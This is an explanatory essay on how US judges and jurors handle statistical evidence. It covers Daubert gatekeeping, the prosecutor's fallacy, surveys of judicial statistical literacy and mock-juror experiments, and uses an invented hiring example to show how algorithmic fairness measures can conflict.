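# How judges and jurors understand statistics, and how to explain algorithmic fairness to them

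## What courts ask judges and jurors to understand

Statistical evidence consists of counts, rates or probabilities that bear on a case, such as how rare a DNA profile is, how often people who took a drug fell ill, or how many women a firm promoted compared with men. Courts in the United States hear it in criminal trials, in suits over harmful products, and in disputes about antitrust, voting rights and employment. Most of the judges and jurors who must act on it have no training in statistics. Each side hires an expert to explain the numbers, but the experts often reach opposite conclusions, and a judge or jury has to resolve the disagreement.

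Algorithmic fairness is a newer subject. Employers and lenders use software that scores people, and computer scientists have proposed various numerical tests for whether these scores treat groups, such as men and women, alike. When somebody sues over an algorithm, judges and jurors face these tests as well as the older statistics. The tests add a new difficulty because the same set of decisions can pass one and fail another.

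### Who decides what

The fact-finder decides the disputed facts of a case. This is the jury if there is one, and otherwise the judge. Before a jury hears an expert, the judge may have to decide whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear, a task lawyers call gatekeeping.

For most of the twentieth century, judges had a fairly simple test for scientific evidence. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded polygraph evidence because the method lacked "general acceptance" among scientists, and courts across the country adopted that test. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a judge could more or less count how many scientists in the relevant field accepted a method. The Supreme Court changed this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin,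 an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken in pregnancy. The Court held that Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert witnesses, makes the trial judge responsible for deciding whether the science is reliable. It listed five factors to consider: whether anyone has tested the method or could, whether it has been through peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and, still, general acceptance. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented from this part of the ruling because he did not think the rule gave judges "either the obligation or the authority to become amateur scientists".

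*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) later allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the expert's data and conclusion is too large, and allowed appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's screening duty to every kind of expert, including a tyre-failure analyst who relied on experience. As amended in December 2023, Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

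At this stage, the judge may not decide which evidence to believe. Once the judge admits expert testimony, any remaining challenge concerns how much weight it deserves, which the fact-finder decides. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022), a suit over a cabin fire, a trial judge excluded a fire investigator's opinion because eyewitnesses contradicted it. The appeals court reversed because comparing the expert's opinion with the eyewitnesses' accounts was the jury's job.

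*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how the division between judge and jury works when the evidence is a number. The government wanted to tell a jury about DNA found on the handle of a gun. Software called STRmix had analysed the DNA mixture and produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 pointing to the defendant. The trial judge excluded the evidence. The appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors (tests on laboratory-made mixtures, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, correct exclusion of non-contributors 99.1% of the time, wide use by government laboratories) and admitted it. Those factors concern whether the software works. Jurors, who have probably never seen a likelihood ratio before, must still decide what "49 million to 1" means for this defendant.

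Whether a discrimination case can have a jury depends on the type of claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact is the use of a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. The federal code section on govinfo, *Damages in cases of intentional discrimination in employment*, allows compensatory and punitive damages for disparate treatment but expressly excludes a practice "that is unlawful because of its disparate impact". Either side may demand a jury when the plaintiff seeks those damages, under the statutory text in Teaching American History's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991). A law-journal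 article also called *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* explains that, until that Act, Title VII offered only equitable relief, meaning remedies such as reinstatement that a judge orders, although victims of race discrimination could already win damages under a statute from after the Civil War.

So a pure disparate-impact claim under Title VII normally goes to a judge alone. Complaints about hiring software will often be disparate-impact complaints, which don't require anyone to have meant harm. Jurors still see the same statistics when a plaintiff offers them as circumstantial evidence of intent, or combines a disparate-impact claim with a claim of intentional discrimination. The federal age discrimination statute also has its own, broader right to a jury. An explanation of a fairness measure therefore has to work for both judges and jurors, though under Title VII a judge is the more likely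 audience.

### Five statistical terms

A fact-finder may first worry that a result is due to luck. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if chance alone were at work. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), the statistics chapter of the manual that federal judges receive, uses the example of Benjamin Spock's 1968 trial for conspiring against the draft. A court clerk had drawn a panel of 350 potential jurors, and 102 of them were women. If the clerk had drawn names at random from a population half female, the expected number would have been 175, and the chance of missing that figure by 73 or more, in either direction, would have been about 4 in a quadrillion. Even a panel with 155 women would have had a p-value of about 4%, below the 5% cutoff that many researchers use for statistical significance.

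The p-value doesn't show how large a quantity is or how precisely it was measured. The standard error shows the precision, by measuring how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. One example comes from Richard Nixon's suit for the value of his presidential papers, which the government impounded after he resigned. His appraisers valued a random sample of 500 of the 20,000 boxes. In Kaye and Stern's simplified version, the sample averaged $2,000 a box, which makes $40 million for the whole collection. The values varied a lot between boxes, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $2,200. Dividing that by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of about $100 a box, or $2 million on the total. The estimate could easily have been $2 million too high or too low because of which boxes were sampled.

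A confidence interval turns this into a range. Going two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of $36 million to $44 million. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. It is not the probability that the papers are worth between $36 million and $44 million, although nearly everyone reads it that way at first. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling. If the appraisers overvalued every box, it would be just as narrow but too high.

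Discrimination cases more often depend on which comparison to make. Kaye and Stern invent a university, modelled closely on real admissions data from Berkeley, that admits 350 of 800 men (44%) and 200 of 600 women (33%). Its engineering college admits half of its applicants of either sex, 300 of 600 men and 100 of 200 women. Its business college admits a quarter, 50 of 200 men and 100 of 400 women. Each college admits men and women at the same rate, but the overall rates differ because most women applied to business, which is harder to get into. The college is a covariate, a characteristic that an analysis takes into account when comparing groups, as it might education or prior convictions. Comparing men and women within each college is called adjusting for the covariate. Regression, the technique experts usually use in court, does something similar with many covariates at once.

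An adjusted comparison isn't always fairer. If the university had steered women towards business, adjusting for college would hide the discrimination. Experts can't determine which covariates to include by arithmetic alone, and in litigation their real dispute is often over that choice.

The last of the five terms, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose investigators find type A blood at a crime scene, and the defendant has type A blood. If the blood is the defendant's, the laboratory was certain to find type A. If it came from an unrelated person, the chance was 42%, the share of the population with that type. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.42, or about 2.4 (the guide mistakenly gives 2.31). The finding is therefore about 2.4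 times as probable if the blood is the defendant's, which helps the prosecution a little.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Several of these definitions contain an "if", and people mix up which event comes after it. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and swapping the two can change the answer. For example, if a fair coin is tossed twice and we know both tosses were heads, the probability of at least one head is 100%. If we know only that at least one toss was heads, the probability that both were is one in three.

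The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent for the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. In a criminal trial, this mistake can lead to a conviction. Suppose the person who left a stain at a crime scene has a trait that 1 person in 1,000 shares. The police find a suspect with the trait in a city where 100,000 other people could have left the stain. About 100 of those others will have the trait by coincidence, so about 101 people match, including the suspect. If there is no other evidence, the suspect is no more likely to be the source than any other match, so the chance that the suspect left the stain is about 1 in 101, or 1%. Someone who commits the fallacy would put it at 99.9%, by treating the 1 in 1,000 frequency of the trait as the chance that the suspect is not the source.

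The match still counts for a great deal. Before it, the suspect was one of 100,001 possible sources. A formula known as Bayes' rule gives the size of the step:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Here the likelihood ratio is 1,000 and the prior odds are 1 to 100,000, so the posterior odds are 1 to 100. The fallacy ignores the other evidence in the case. If witnesses and other evidence had already made it 20% likely that the suspect was the source (odds of 1 to 4), the same match would raise the probability to 99.6%.

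Thompson (1989), in *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?*, repeats an example that he and a colleague had devised to illustrate the error. Suppose every lawyer has a briefcase, compared with 10% of people overall. Nobody would conclude that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, because far more people are not lawyers. With blood types and hair, it is less obvious how many other people would match, and even experts can make the error. In *State v. Carlson*, a murder case that reached the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1978, a hair analyst told the jury that there was one chance in 4,500 that head hairs recovered from the victim "were not Carlson's". The analyst's research concerned how often hairs from two different people match, so it could not support a statement about whose hairs these were. Thompson points out that thousands of other people must have had similar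 hair. The court ruled that the jury should not have heard the figure, but mainly because it feared that a precise-sounding number would make something uncertain seem proven.

"One in 1,000" is also the chance of an innocent match only if the police did not choose the suspect for having the trait. Thompson imagines a victim found clutching a long red hair, and a neighbour whom the police arrest partly for having long red hair. Suppose a laboratory then reports a match of a kind that occurs in one in 4,500 comparisons of hairs from different people. If the neighbour is innocent, the chance of a match is far higher than one in 4,500, because the police had already selected for hair colour and length.

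People can make the same reversal with a p-value. A p-value of 4% means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 4% of the time. It does not mean there is a 4% chance that the gap is due to chance, much less a 96% chance that the employer discriminated.

### One set of hiring decisions, measured several ways

Most fairness measures for algorithms are also conditional probabilities. An invented example shows how they can give different results. An employer uses software to choose among 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Suppose for now that everyone agrees on who is qualified.

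| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 8 | 12 |
| All applicants selected | 56 | 44 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and the software fails this test because its rate is 56% for one group and 44% for group B. The impact ratio is another way to express the gap. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Group B's impact ratio is 44 divided by 56, or 79%, just under the 80% that federal agencies use as a rough warning threshold.

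With so few applicants, the gap could plausibly be due to chance. It is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points in favour of group B to 26 points in favour of group A. The p-value is about 9%. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same percentages, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance.

In hiring, the false negative rate is the share of qualified people who are rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who are selected. (Kaye and Stern's glossary uses "false positive" to mean rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, so two experts in one trial could use the phrase in different senses.) The software rejects 12 of the 60 qualified people in group A and 8 of the 40 in group B, which is 20% in each group. It selects 8 of the 40 unqualified people in A and 12 of the 60 in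 B, also 20%. Equal opportunity requires one of these error rates, usually the false negative rate, to be equal across groups, and equalized odds requires both to be equal. The software meets both requirements exactly. The gap in selection rates disappears when people are compared with others of the same qualification status, just as comparing within colleges removed the gap in the university example.

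The last row of the table shows how likely a selected person is to be qualified, rather than how likely a qualified person is to be selected. In group A, 48 of the 56 people selected are qualified, or 86%. In group B, 32 of 44 are, or 73%. The decisions are unequal again by this measure, because the groups started with different odds of being qualified, 60 to 40 in group A and 40 to 60 in group B. In both groups the software is four times as likely to select a qualified person as an unqualified one, so selection carries a likelihood ratio of 4 as evidence of being qualified. Multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives 6 to 1 for group A and 8 to 3 for group B, which are the same as 86% and 73%. A lawyer for a rejected applicant from group A might present these percentages as proof that group B faced a lower bar, but that would be wrong.

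The employer cannot satisfy everyone by adjusting the software. Suppose it selects 12 more people from group B, so that 56 are selected from each group. Only 8 qualified people in group B are still without an offer, so at least 4 of the 12 must be unqualified. Even in that best case, group B's false negative rate drops to zero while its false positive rate rises to 16 in 60, or 27%. The employer now has demographic parity but unequal error rates, and the share of qualified people among those selected from group B is 71%, slightly lower than before. As long as the two groups contain different shares of qualified people, the employer can equalize both error rates and selection rates only by selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make the software useless.

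Somebody therefore has to choose which comparison matters, and the choice depends partly on the assumption that everyone agrees on who is qualified, which may well not hold in a real dispute. If "qualified" means a high rating from past managers, and those managers underrated people in group B, then 40 is the wrong number of qualified people in group B, and the error rates in the table are equal only by the managers' standard. Selection rates do not depend on who is labeled qualified, so a plaintiff is likely to start with them. The employer is likely to answer with the error rates.

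## Surveys and tests of judges

When the Supreme Court sent the *Daubert* case back, the court of appeals had to apply the new reliability test to the Bendectin evidence. In their 1995 opinion, the appeals judges called themselves "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". Faigman (2025) quotes them in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* and adds that many scholars have remarked on judges' innumeracy and none has refuted it.

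How poorly judges seem to understand statistics depends a lot on how researchers measure it. Some researchers have asked what judges studied at university or what training they have had since. Others have asked judges to explain a term, or have given them a flawed study or a probability and recorded what they did with it. A judge could easily fail to define "error rate" in a telephone survey and still notice in court that a laboratory had never checked its results.

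### Education and training

Laser (2025), in *Scientific Educations Among U.S. Judges*, surveyed active Article III judges, the life-tenured judges of the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, and found that only 7.35% had majored in science or technology. Laser asked them by phone and email because little public information exists about what they studied, especially for those appointed decades ago.

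Judges are much like other lawyers in this respect. About 6% of lawyers have a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and Faigman reports that 6.6% of law school applicants in 2023 had such majors. So the shortage begins before law school, and there is no sign that presidents pass over scientifically trained lawyers when they choose judges.

A college major is a poor measure of statistical knowledge. Psychology and economics majors have often taken more statistics than chemistry majors, and a major doesn't show what a judge has learned since college. Laser accepts that people can learn science in other ways, but still recommends appointing more judges with scientific training, especially to district courts that hear complex cases. Laser also acknowledges that this policy might make the judiciary less diverse or too close to industry.

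Training on the job could fill the gap, but most judges seem to get little of it. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, surveyed 164 judges from 39 states about forensic science, the kind of evidence that crime laboratories produce. Just under 30% reported more than a week of training in it. *Results from a National Survey of Judges Support New Efforts to Expand Scientific Evidence Education*, from the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE) at Iowa State University, breaks this training down by subject. About 77% of the judges had been trained in the legal standards for admitting forensic evidence, but only 24.1% had any training in statistical methods. Many had learned that they must consider a method's error rate but not how to estimate one. These judges have probably had more training than most, because they had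 all attended programmes at the National Judicial College, which trains judges from across the country.

Judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers, and they reported excluding a higher share of forensic evidence. The training may not be the cause, since sceptical judges may be more likely to sign up for it. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* also reports no link between judges' training and how reliable they thought the various forensic methods were, so judges with more training were apparently no better at recognising which evidence to exclude.

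### Explaining the *Daubert* factors

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) measured judges' understanding by surveying 400 state court judges, using a random sample designed to represent state judges as a whole. The first part was a structured telephone interview, with a response rate of 71%. For the second part, judges could choose between the telephone and a postal questionnaire, and 81% responded. These rates are high for busy professionals, so an unusual group of volunteers probably doesn't explain the results.

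The 400 judges in the sample overwhelmingly supported their gatekeeping role, whether or not their state had adopted *Daubert*. But only 5% (about 20 judges) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% (about 16) showed a clear understanding of error rate.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is wrong. "This drug doubles the rate of birth defects" is falsifiable, because researchers can compare the rates with and without the drug. "This drug harms only susceptible babies" is not falsifiable if the only way to tell that a baby was susceptible is that the drug harmed it. An error rate is how often a method gives the wrong answer, and a method usually has at least two. For example, the DNA software in *Gissantaner* wrongly included non-contributors 0.9% of the time, but that rate does not measure how often it misses people whose DNA is in the mixture.

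The figures count only judges who showed a *clear* understanding, so the remainder includes judges who gave vague or incomplete answers as well as those who were mistaken. People sometimes misreport these results as showing that 95% of judges had the concepts wrong. An interview is also very unlike a judge's work, because in a real dispute over an expert the judge has written arguments from both sides and time to look things up.

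"Falsifiability" is a particularly unfair word to ask judges about. It comes from the philosophy of science, and the Supreme Court introduced it to most judges by quoting the philosopher Karl Popper in *Daubert*. In his dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist admitted that he did not know what the majority meant by it. A judge who always asks experts "has anyone tested this?" is applying the idea, but could still be unable to explain the word.

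There is some evidence that judges apply ideas they can't define. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Diamond, 2014) found that judges often assess error implicitly in their rulings, considering how an expert's method could have gone wrong without stating an error rate or using the term. This finding only partly defends judges. Looking for possible sources of error may reveal that a sample was contaminated, but equal opportunity and equalized odds require comparing error rates, and to do that a judge has to know what each rate is a percentage of. For algorithmic fairness, I would therefore take the 4% figure more seriously than the 5%.

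The judges gave more weight to general acceptance, the test from *Frye*, than to any other *Daubert* factor. In published opinions from those years, judges were examining experts more actively, but they also still relied mainly on the older test. This makes sense if the other factors confused them, because a judge can find out whether scientists accept a method without understanding how it works.

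### Spotting a flawed study

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, had judges read a description of an expert's study and decide whether to admit the evidence. Some judges read about a valid study, and others read a flawed version with a missing control group, a confound, or a risk of experimenter bias. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

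To illustrate these flaws, suppose an expert claims that watching a certain film makes managers rate female applicants lower. If every manager in the study watched the film, there is no control group, so nobody knows how they would have rated the women otherwise. If the managers who watched it were given weaker applicants than those who didn't, the film is confounded with applicant quality, and either could explain the low ratings. If the researcher who scored the managers' comments knew who had watched the film, the researcher's expectations could have affected the scores.

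Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the study's validity nor peer review affected their decisions, although peer review is one of the *Daubert* factors. Most of the judges excluded the study whether it was good or bad, so they were not letting bad science through. Because so few were willing to admit it, there was little room for a flaw to lower the number further.

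The judges' ratings of the study are more informative. Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher, and the confounded study lower, than untrained judges did. Training made no difference to ratings of the studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. In discrimination cases the confound is probably the most important of the three flaws, because an analyst creates one by leaving out a covariate that matters, like the choice of college in the admissions example. So scientific training helped with the flaw that judges most need to catch in these cases, though judges who chose that training may have differed from the others in other ways.

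Judges who thought the study was valid were more likely to admit it, so they were at least trying to apply the right criterion. Their decisions were also correlated with how well they thought jurors could evaluate scientific evidence and how well cross-examination and opposing experts would expose flaws. A judge who trusts these safeguards may admit a study expecting someone else to catch its mistakes.

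Judges who can't easily assess the research may go by the expert's field instead. *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, by O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, analysed 575 federal district court decisions on contested expert evidence. Judges favoured natural scientists and medical experts over social scientists, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences among the experts, judges and cases. The social scientists' evidence may have been weaker in ways the adjustment missed. But if judges are using the field as a shortcut, the economists and psychologists who often testify about hiring would be at a disadvantage.

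Judges may also assess research by whether they like its conclusion. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a study in which law students and state judges evaluated research on the death penalty, including whether it deters crime. They rated the research more highly when its results matched their own views. Many people have equally firm views about discrimination.

### Base rates

The prosecutor's fallacy ignores the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence in the case. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested whether 167 federal magistrate judges would make this kind of mistake. Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in the district courts and also try some cases.

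In their problem, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Government inspectors find that a negligently secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, that a safely secured barrel has a 1% chance, and that workers secure barrels negligently 1 time in 1,000. The judges estimated how likely it was that negligence caused the accident by choosing one of four ranges: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%.

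It is easiest to see the answer by imagining a million barrels.

| | Break loose | Stay in place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligently secured | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safely secured | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Workers negligently secured 900 (8.3%) of the 10,890 barrels that break loose. The fall is strong evidence of negligence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but negligence is so rare in this warehouse that an innocent explanation is still much more likely.

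*Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the same researchers, reports that about 40% of the judges chose the correct range. Another 40% or so chose 76–100%, apparently mistaking the 90% chance of a fall when there is negligence for the chance of negligence when there is a fall.

Guthrie and colleagues call the judges' performance admirable compared with that of doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem. That seems too generous to me.

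The doctors had to produce a number, whereas the judges chose from four ranges, so a judge who guessed at random had a one in four chance of being right. A judge could also have picked the correct range, the lowest, just by noticing that negligence was rare, without knowing how to combine the three figures.

On the other hand, some judges may have been misled by remembering the law rather than ignoring the numbers. The problem comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case that most American lawyers read as students. In that case, the court allowed a jury to infer negligence from the fall of a barrel alone. Researchers also debate how much people neglect base rates outside such puzzles, and Guthrie and colleagues cite an article by Jonathan Koehler arguing that psychologists have overstated this neglect.

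A second test had no legal content. In June 2006, Guthrie and colleagues gave a questionnaire to judges at a conference of Florida's circuit courts, the main trial courts in the state. It included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the judges had to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

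The 252 judges who answered all three puzzles got an average of 1.23 right. Students had averaged 1.18 at the University of Michigan, 1.43 at Harvard and 2.18 at MIT. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, 28% of the judges were right and 69% gave the wrong answer of 10 cents. The judges who said 10 cents found the puzzle easier than those who solved it did, estimating on average that 91% of the judges in the room would get it right, compared with 65%.

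The judges filled in anonymous questionnaires in about 15 minutes, with no reward for correct answers, and they surely take more care over a real case. Guthrie and colleagues respond that the room was silent, the judges knew they would see the group's results, and they were very keen to discuss the puzzles afterwards. The average score may even overstate how well the judges did, because it excludes 43 who left a puzzle blank.

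Guthrie and colleagues also found a task on which judges resisted a common bias. In the scenario, a police officer smelled what might be drugs near a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to issue a warrant to search it. Others learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon, and had to decide whether to admit the evidence. What the search turned up has no bearing on whether it was justified, and the two groups ruled for the police at almost the same rate, 24% in the first and 28% in the second. The researchers suggest that the detailed law on searches served as a warning not to trust a first reaction. Judges get no such warning with the barrel problem or with most statistical evidence.

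### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists increasingly want to report their results as likelihood ratios, and many call this the logically correct approach. A laboratory can estimate the ratio but not the probability that the suspect left a trace, because that also depends on the other evidence, which the laboratory hasn't seen.

Suppose a report states that a shoeprint is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made it than if another shoe did. Readers can very easily mistake this for "the suspect's shoe is 1,000 times more likely than another shoe to have made the print". This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

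Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether criminal judges, defence lawyers and forensic professionals understood the conclusions of fictitious forensic reports of this kind. The judges and lawyers did poorly, mainly but not only because of the prosecutor's fallacy. The lawyers' results are troubling because defence lawyers should object when a prosecutor or judge misreads a report.

The forensic professionals did far better, as expected since many of them write this way themselves, but they still made many mistakes. An expert who misreads a likelihood ratio may repeat the mistake when testifying, as the hair analyst in *State v. Carlson* did with a different statistic.

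Participants in the Dutch study also thought they understood the reports better than their answers showed. Researchers distinguish objective understanding, which is what people can show they have understood, from subjective understanding, which is what they believe they have understood. Because the two can differ, it is risky to rely on judges' own view of whether an explanation was clear. Federal judges may appoint a neutral expert but rarely do, and Steiner-Dillon (2019), in *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, argues that this is partly because they don't notice when they need one.

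### Whether judges do better than lay people

Courts often assume that judges reason better than jurors. Steiner-Dillon gives the example of *Schultz v. Butcher* (1994), a boating accident suit that a judge tried without a jury. The judge excluded evidence that the defendant had been drinking, calling it unfairly prejudicial. The appeals court set the judgment aside because it thought a judge could hear such evidence and disregard any improper inference from it. Some courts also apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony less strictly when there is no jury, on the theory that judges can evaluate the testimony themselves.

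After reviewing the research, Steiner-Dillon concludes that judges are less prone than lay people to some errors, but that the differences are generally small. On complex evidence outside the law, judges have little advantage over jurors.

The studies of judges mostly support this, although few of them test judges and ordinary jurors on the same task. The best evidence in the judges' favour is the survey by Garrett and colleagues, in which judges tended to underestimate the error rates of forensic methods, but much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. They rated DNA as the most reliable method and bite marks and shoeprints as the least, which fits the scientific literature fairly well. Judges could have learned about these particular methods from cases and training, so the survey doesn't show that they would be better than anyone else at reasoning about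 a number they had never seen before.

On the bat-and-ball puzzles, judges scored about as well as students at selective universities and much better than students at some others, such as the University of Toledo, who averaged 0.57. Judges would therefore probably outscore a typical juror. But experienced judges did no better than newer ones, so the advantage probably comes from education and ability rather than from judging. Jurors can also correct one another, while a trial judge usually decides alone. Judges and juries agree on most verdicts, but they could do so without either understanding the statistics.

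This matters for claims about hiring software because a pure disparate-impact claim under Title VII normally has no jury. The same judge decides whether the expert is reliable and what the numbers mean, and may therefore apply a looser standard of reliability. If the judge misunderstands the evidence when assessing reliability, no separate fact-finder can correct the mistake when the case is decided.

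None of these tests required judges to interpret a fairness measure. The closest is the barrel problem, which has the same structure as the hiring example in the previous section. Confusing the chance of a fall given negligence with the chance of negligence given a fall is like confusing the share of qualified people who are selected with the share of selected people who are qualified. About 40% of the magistrate judges seem to have confused the two chances in the barrel problem, even though it had only three numbers and no opposing lawyer was encouraging the mistake.

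## Experiments with mock jurors

Courts sometimes keep a statistic from the jury because they expect jurors to misread it. In *State v. Kim* (1987), a Minnesota rape case, the defendant's genetic markers matched those in a semen sample, and about 3.6% of people have that combination. The state's Supreme Court kept the 3.6% from the jury because it feared that jurors would take it for the probability that he was innocent. Thompson recounts that Michael Saks and Robert Kidd, by contrast, thought it would be hard to get jurors to use such numbers at all, having reviewed psychological studies in which people mostly ignored background statistics. Starting in the 1980s, researchers tested both predictions on mock jurors, people who judge a simulated case for a study.

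### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, mock jurors read about a crime and estimate the probability that the suspect is guilty. They then learn that a forensic test links the suspect to the crime, read a statistic about how common such a match is, and estimate the probability again. The researchers give different groups different versions of the statistic, or of the lawyers' arguments about it, and see whether the estimates differ. They also compare the change in the estimates with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

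In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave 144 undergraduates an invented case in which a man in a ski mask robs a liquor store. The police stop a suspect nearby who fits the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing, and they find the mask and the money in a trash can. On this evidence, the students put the probability of guilt at 25% on average. Their average estimate rose to 63% after they read that hair in the mask matched the suspect's and that 2% of people have hair that would match.

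The starting probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The suspect's hair was certain to match if he is guilty and had a 2% chance of matching if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50. Under Bayes' rule, the starting odds are multiplied by this ratio, which gives 50 to 3, or a probability of about 94% (the researchers' own figure is 93%). The students' average of 63% is odds of about 1.7 to 1, which is about five times the starting odds. On average, then, they treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 as if the ratio were about 5. Researchers call the ratio implied by people's answers the effective likelihood ratio.

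A mock juror can start from any estimate and still satisfy Bayes' rule, because the comparison concerns only how much the juror revises it. But the figure of 50 depends on assumptions that a sensible person might reject. Someone who thinks the laboratory may have made a mistake, or that the suspect may once have worn the mask for an innocent reason, should end up below 94%.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite

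About 13% of the students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the answer they would get by treating the 2% as the probability of innocence. A student who began with a 50% probability of guilt could also have correctly reached 98%, but the students' comments afterwards confirmed that they had committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

Another 12% did not change their estimates at all. Thompson and Schumann call this the defence attorney's fallacy, which is to treat a match as worthless because other people would match too. In a city of a million people, about 20,000 would have hair like the suspect's, but hardly any of them were near the store in the right clothes. The match rules out 98% of the other people who might have done it and leaves the man the police already suspected.

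Describing the same evidence in different words affected which mistake people made. Some students read that there was only a 2% chance of the suspect's hair matching if he were innocent. Of these, 22% gave the answer that fits the prosecutor's fallacy and 8% gave the one that fits its opposite. Others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Of these, 4% gave the first answer and 17% gave the second.

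Thompson and Schumann then tested whether people could recognise the fallacies when lawyers argued for them. Mock jurors read one argument for each fallacy in a case involving a blood type that 1% of people share. Of these jurors, 29% accepted the prosecution's argument and 68% accepted the defence's. Only 22% correctly rejected both. More than half then gave the blood evidence no weight in their estimates, while 4% answered as the prosecutor's fallacy would suggest.

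A later experiment by the same researchers was much closer to a trial. The 116 mock jurors watched a four-hour video based on a real murder case, with experienced lawyers and a real judge. The defendant's blood markers matched blood at the scene, and 2% of people have those markers. The video had five versions with different closing arguments, and one version left out the blood evidence. Before deliberating, about half the jurors voted guilty, with no significant difference between versions. They then deliberated in groups of six. Where the prosecutor had argued the fallacy and the defence had not replied with its own, the share voting guilty rose to 70%. In the other versions it fell to between 17% and 30%.

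An unanswered argument of less than a minute seems to have made a large difference, but there were only about four juries for each version, and members of the same jury influence one another. The group that heard only the prosecutor's fallacy also came closest to the Bayes' rule estimate. Thompson asks what courts should do if the only way to get jurors to weigh such evidence properly is to trick them.

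### Telling strong evidence from weak

If jurors give strong and weak statistics the same weight, the number the expert reports makes no difference. This may be a worse problem than giving statistics too little weight on average.

Small differences in how common a blood type is and how often a test reports a false match can greatly change the probability of guilt. Suppose a mock juror thinks a suspect is 10% likely to be guilty and then hears of a blood match. If 1% of people have that blood type and the test falsely reports a match 1% of the time, the probability of guilt should rise to about 85%. If both figures are 5%, it should rise to only 53%.

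Thompson, Britton and Schumann varied these two figures. Mock jurors who saw several cases together could tell which evidence was stronger. But when each person saw only one case, as a real juror does, those with the strongest evidence gave it no more weight than those with the weakest. Deliberation did not help: in a version with group discussion, Bayes' rule implied a 64% probability of guilt for the strong evidence and 22% for the weak, but the mock jurors' average estimates were 66% and 65%.

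People also have trouble noticing when a match partly repeats the reason for suspicion, as in the example of the neighbour with long red hair. In another study, participants read about a man whom the police suspected of burglary partly because he and the burglar were both black. They then compared a match on sickle-cell trait, which is much more common among black people, with a match on an invented trait that was just as rare overall but equally common in every race. The match on the invented trait is stronger evidence because it doesn't overlap with what the police already knew about the burglar's race. Across most of the cases in the study, about a third of participants chose the stronger evidence, about what guessing would produce. After up to 20 minutes of discussion, roughly half were still wrong.

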